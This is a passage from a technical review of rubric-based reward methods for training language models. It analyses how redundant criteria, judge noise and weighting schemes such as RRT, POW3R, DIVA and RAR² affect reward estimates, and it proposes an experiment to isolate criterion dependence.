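RRT with half of the criteria judged matched the points reward with all of them judged. It made 49% fewer judge requests on Medical and Science, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time. Choosing criteria by information added only 0.7 points over choosing them at random, so RRT itself was the main reason quality held up with fewer criteria. Judging only half of the criteria removed nearly all of RRT's lead over the fully judged points reward, while judging 80% preserved most of it.

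### What near-copies do to the estimate

The score that Yazdani and colleagues prove to be best for small differences in quality is the slope of the log-likelihood, whose signal-to-noise ratio equals the rubric's Fisher information. The proof adds up the variances of the separate verdicts, which is valid only if they are independent at fixed quality, and the paper's appendix notes that information doesn't add up for duplicates. (Even under independence, the theorem covers the slope and not exactly the most probable quality, which RRT uses as the reward.)

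The medicine rubric shows how much the guarantee can overstate the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose each of the six criteria alone has a ratio of 1 and the four readability criteria correlate at 0.5 once quality is fixed. The theorem gives a ratio of 6, but an equally weighted score has a ratio of 6² / (4 + 12 × 0.5 + 2) = 3.0, and the best weighted sum has a ratio of 3.6.

The reward also grows when a rubric repeats a criterion. A rollout that meets a single criterion of difficulty 0 gets a reward of 0.51. If the rubric includes that criterion four times, the reward is 1.06.

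The predicted difficulties might correct the balance by giving a rollout more reward for meeting hard criteria. For example, suppose rollout A meets only the four readability criteria and rollout B meets only the dose and interaction criteria. Every criterion has a discrimination of 1. The readability criteria have a difficulty of 0, and the other two have higher difficulties.

| Difficulty of dose and interaction | Reward of A | Reward of B |
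|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.91 |

B never overtakes A, even at a difficulty of 4, the highest the network can predict. At that difficulty, a response of average quality would almost never meet either accuracy criterion. The same pattern holds for the real verdicts on Medical and Science, where RRT with equal discriminations only broke ties and never reversed the order of two rollouts that met different numbers of criteria.

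B could come out ahead only if the criteria differed in discrimination, and dependence tends to shift discrimination against B. The single-quality model fitted earlier to this rubric's correlations gives each readability criterion about 4.6 times the discrimination of an accuracy criterion. Together, the readability criteria would then outweigh the two accuracy criteria by nine to one, rather than the two to one of a plain count.

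RRT's network partly protects against this because it processes one criterion at a time and is trained on thousands of rubrics. It gives "avoids jargon" the same parameters whether or not the rubric also contains "uses plain language", so one unusual rubric can't inflate them much. A penalty that pulls every discrimination toward 1 also limits the inflation. But if readability criteria usually appear in clusters, each cluster pulls the estimated quality toward readability, and the network then learns to assign such criteria high discriminations.

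Selecting criteria by information has a more direct problem, because it can favor redundant criteria. Suppose the accuracy criteria, dose and interaction, have difficulty 1, the readability criteria have difficulty 0, and half of the rollouts meet each readability criterion. Before any judging, a readability criterion provides 0.64 units of information per rollout and an accuracy criterion provides 0.44. After the judge has applied "uses plain language", the values are 0.58 and 0.42. The method therefore selects another readability criterion, even if it is an exact copy of the first and adds no information. If the judge can apply only three criteria, all three will be about readability and the dose will not be checked.

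The program calculates that those three criteria provide 1.9 units of information about a response of average quality. If their verdicts correlate at 0.5, they provide only 0.96. One readability criterion and the two accuracy criteria would have provided 1.5. A program could avoid the mistake by judging one criterion in a group and then reducing the information it assigns to the remaining criteria, as a testlet model would.

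How often this happened in the actual training runs is unknown. In most rubrics a small minority of pairs are redundant, and the selection still did better than chance on average.

### Errors that follow the response

The earlier noise experiments, in which the researchers corrupted some of the judge's verdicts, are relevant to a related weakness. The table adds more kinds of error, all at a corruption level of 0.20. It shows how much closer RRT stayed to the clean advantages than the plain share of criteria met did. RRT used parameters fitted to each rubric's corrupted verdicts. The last two columns count the combinations of dataset, policy and group size in which one method was clearly better.

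| Where the errors fell | Mean difference for RRT (points) | RRT better | RRT worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random within 30% of the criteria | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| On the least discriminating criteria | +2.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrongly accepted criteria, spread evenly | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| At random on all criteria | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrongly accepted criteria, mostly in longer responses | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |

When errors affect only some criteria, the verdicts on those criteria stop agreeing with the rest of the rubric, so their fitted discriminations fall and they have less influence.

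The two rows with wrongly accepted criteria are the most useful comparison for dependence because the researchers matched their expected number of flipped verdicts. When leniency depended on response length, RRT's small advantage became a small disadvantage, a swing of 1.9 points. As with halo, the model counts agreement among the raised verdicts as evidence of quality. The plain share of criteria met is also wrong, but it doesn't give more weight to criteria that agree with one another.

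Both effects are modest, and the comparison favours the plain share because the target is itself a plain share of criteria met. On RaR Science, RRT's ranking of rollouts depends less than the points ranking on which half of a rubric one uses. The rank correlation between rankings from two random halves rose from 0.12 with points to 0.28 with RRT, probably in large part because points tie so many rollouts there. On Medical, the correlation was 0.27 under either reward. Near-copies of a criterion can land in opposite halves, though, which would make the halves agree for reasons unrelated to overall quality.

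### Weighting by contrast, variance or stability

Several simpler methods keep the weighted sum and adjust the weights to the current rollouts. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents POW3R, which multiplies each criterion's human-assigned weight by a factor that grows with the standard deviation of its verdicts across rollouts. This shifts weight away from criteria whose verdicts don't vary, which were about half of all criteria in the paper's tests. Limits on the factor prevent any criterion from dominating or vanishing.

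POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, each averaged over three runs, and reached its final level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In other groups' experiments, POW3R beat the ordinary rubric reward in two studies, by Yazdani and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, but did worse than it in the *Rubric Dropout* study.

DIVA, introduced in *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), weights each item by the variance of its verdicts. It raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, by 11.8%. Cook and colleagues say the weighting keeps trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward. It does remove trivial items, since their verdicts hardly vary. But a redundant item's verdicts vary exactly as much as those of the original, so both items get the same weight and the requirement still counts twice.

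Weighting by variance also widens existing differences in how much variance each criterion contributes to the reward. If two criteria are uncorrelated, and 50% of rollouts meet the first while 95% meet the second, the first contributes 5.3 times as much variance as the second under equal weights. It contributes 28 times as much if the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, as in POW3R without its limits, and 146 times as much with DIVA's weights. Such weighting may speed up learning, but it doesn't give a better estimate of quality. Under the logistic model with equal discriminations and local independence, equal weights give the best estimate.

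Noise in the judge's verdicts can also create variance. When Yazdani and colleagues corrupted 30% of the criteria on Medical, the similarity to the clean advantages was 56% for RRT, 50% for the plain share of criteria met, 44% for POW3R and 39% for DIVA. The order was the same on the other three datasets.

RAR² addresses this problem with the reliability score described earlier, which it computes from five verdicts on every rollout and criterion. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same rollout, the reliability of the average of five is

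$$\rho = \frac{5\phi}{1+4\phi}$$

The reward includes a criterion only if it has a weight of 8 or more or if the probability that $\rho$ is at least one half reaches 0.55. On five test sets, this filtering raised the average score by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 3.7 for a 30-billion-parameter one, and it beat POW3R by 1.6 and 1.9 points, respectively. Removing the same share of criteria at random made the policy worse than removing none, so the gain depended on which criteria were removed.

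Yin and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on rubric scores. Experts who didn't know which policy had written which response preferred the RAR² policy in 72 of 100 medical pairs and the other policy in 9. In 100 pairs from law and finance, they preferred the RAR² policy in 79 and the other in 18. Neither RRT nor POW3R reports comparable evidence in its main results. However, the method is sensitive to its cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.70 removed a quarter of the medical criteria, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained with the ordinary reward on every test set.

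None of these three methods compares the verdicts on different criteria, so none gives less weight to near-duplicate criteria, and a judge that consistently favours long responses will look perfectly stable.

POW3R does correct some overlap, independently of contrast, by giving every category of criteria, such as completeness or style, the same total weight. If the medicine rubric had one category for readability and one for accuracy, rollouts A and B would tie at 0.5, because adding a fifth readability criterion couldn't increase readability's share. This works only if overlapping criteria fall in the same category. The categories can also merge separate requirements. For example, a HealthBench rubric that Tyagi and colleagues print puts advice to change caffeine intake and advice to seek a medical evaluation together under completeness.

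### Choosing criteria for a benchmark

In evaluation, researchers compare a fixed set of systems and can reuse the same criteria. *CalibratedRubric* selects a short list from a large pool in two stages. It first drops criteria on which the judges disagree too often. It then fits an item response model and adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

$$U(S) = \sum_g \pi_g \log\bigl(1 + I_S(\theta_g)\bigr)$$

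Here $I_S(\theta_g)$ is the total information of the selected criteria at ability level $\theta_g$, and $\pi_g$ is the weight of that level. Because of the logarithm, additional information counts for less at levels where the selected criteria already provide a lot.

On financial tasks that support a decision, this method needed 49 criteria to reach a target correlation with the full ranking of systems, while random selection needed 131. It also beat random selection on all six sets of verdicts. On a legal benchmark, Cohen's kappa with human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743, but this gain came from the filter on judge agreement, so it is not evidence for the item response model.

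The logarithm discounts criteria by difficulty, not by content, so it doesn't guard against redundancy. Once the list includes "uses plain language", a paraphrase of that criterion loses exactly as much value as an unrelated criterion with the same parameters. The confidence intervals in *CalibratedRubric* and the guarantee for its selection method both depend on local independence. The intervals come from resampling individual criteria, which treats two near-copies as separate draws. They are probably too narrow wherever criteria overlap, so the method could report a difference between two systems that the evidence doesn't support.

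### An experiment to isolate dependence

The published comparisons measure what happens when an item response model replaces a weighted sum. None of them measures what happens when the model also accounts for dependence, which Yazdani and colleagues suggest as a next step. Separating the two requires four rewards, all computed from the same verdicts:

| | Criteria treated as independent | Dependence modelled |
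|---|---|---|
| Sum | Weighted share of criteria met | Average within each group, then a weighted sum |
| Item response model | RRT | RRT with a testlet effect for each group |

The difference between the two entries in the bottom row would be the gain from modelling dependence in an item response model. If simple averaging, in the top row, did as well, the more complicated model would be unnecessary. Rubric writers should group the criteria beforehand and state how much each group matters. Otherwise a change in the intended emphasis could be mistaken for a better estimate.

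The experiment could be run with less compute by skipping training. One could start with rubrics that have little overlap and add one, three or seven paraphrases of a single criterion. The paraphrases add no new requirements, so the advantages should hardly change, apart from a small improvement where the judge is inconsistent. With 48 rollouts per prompt, one could measure how far each reward drifts from its original ranking. Adding the same number of distinct criteria to other copies of the rubric would show how much drift to expect from lengthening a rubric.

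This version would show whether a reward resists duplication, but not whether it identifies better responses. To test that, experts should choose between whole responses without seeing the rubric, as they did for RAR². The share of criteria met can't be the outcome measure because it counts every paraphrase of a criterion.

The full version would train a policy on each reward several times. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on a single benchmark requires about eight runs per reward. Each RRT result comes from a single run. Detecting a smaller difference would take more runs, and the effect on typical rubrics may well be smaller, because the independence checks on RRT's data found only slightly more redundant pairs than chance would produce. The study should therefore include rubrics with large groups of related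 criteria, where a testlet effect could correct the most.
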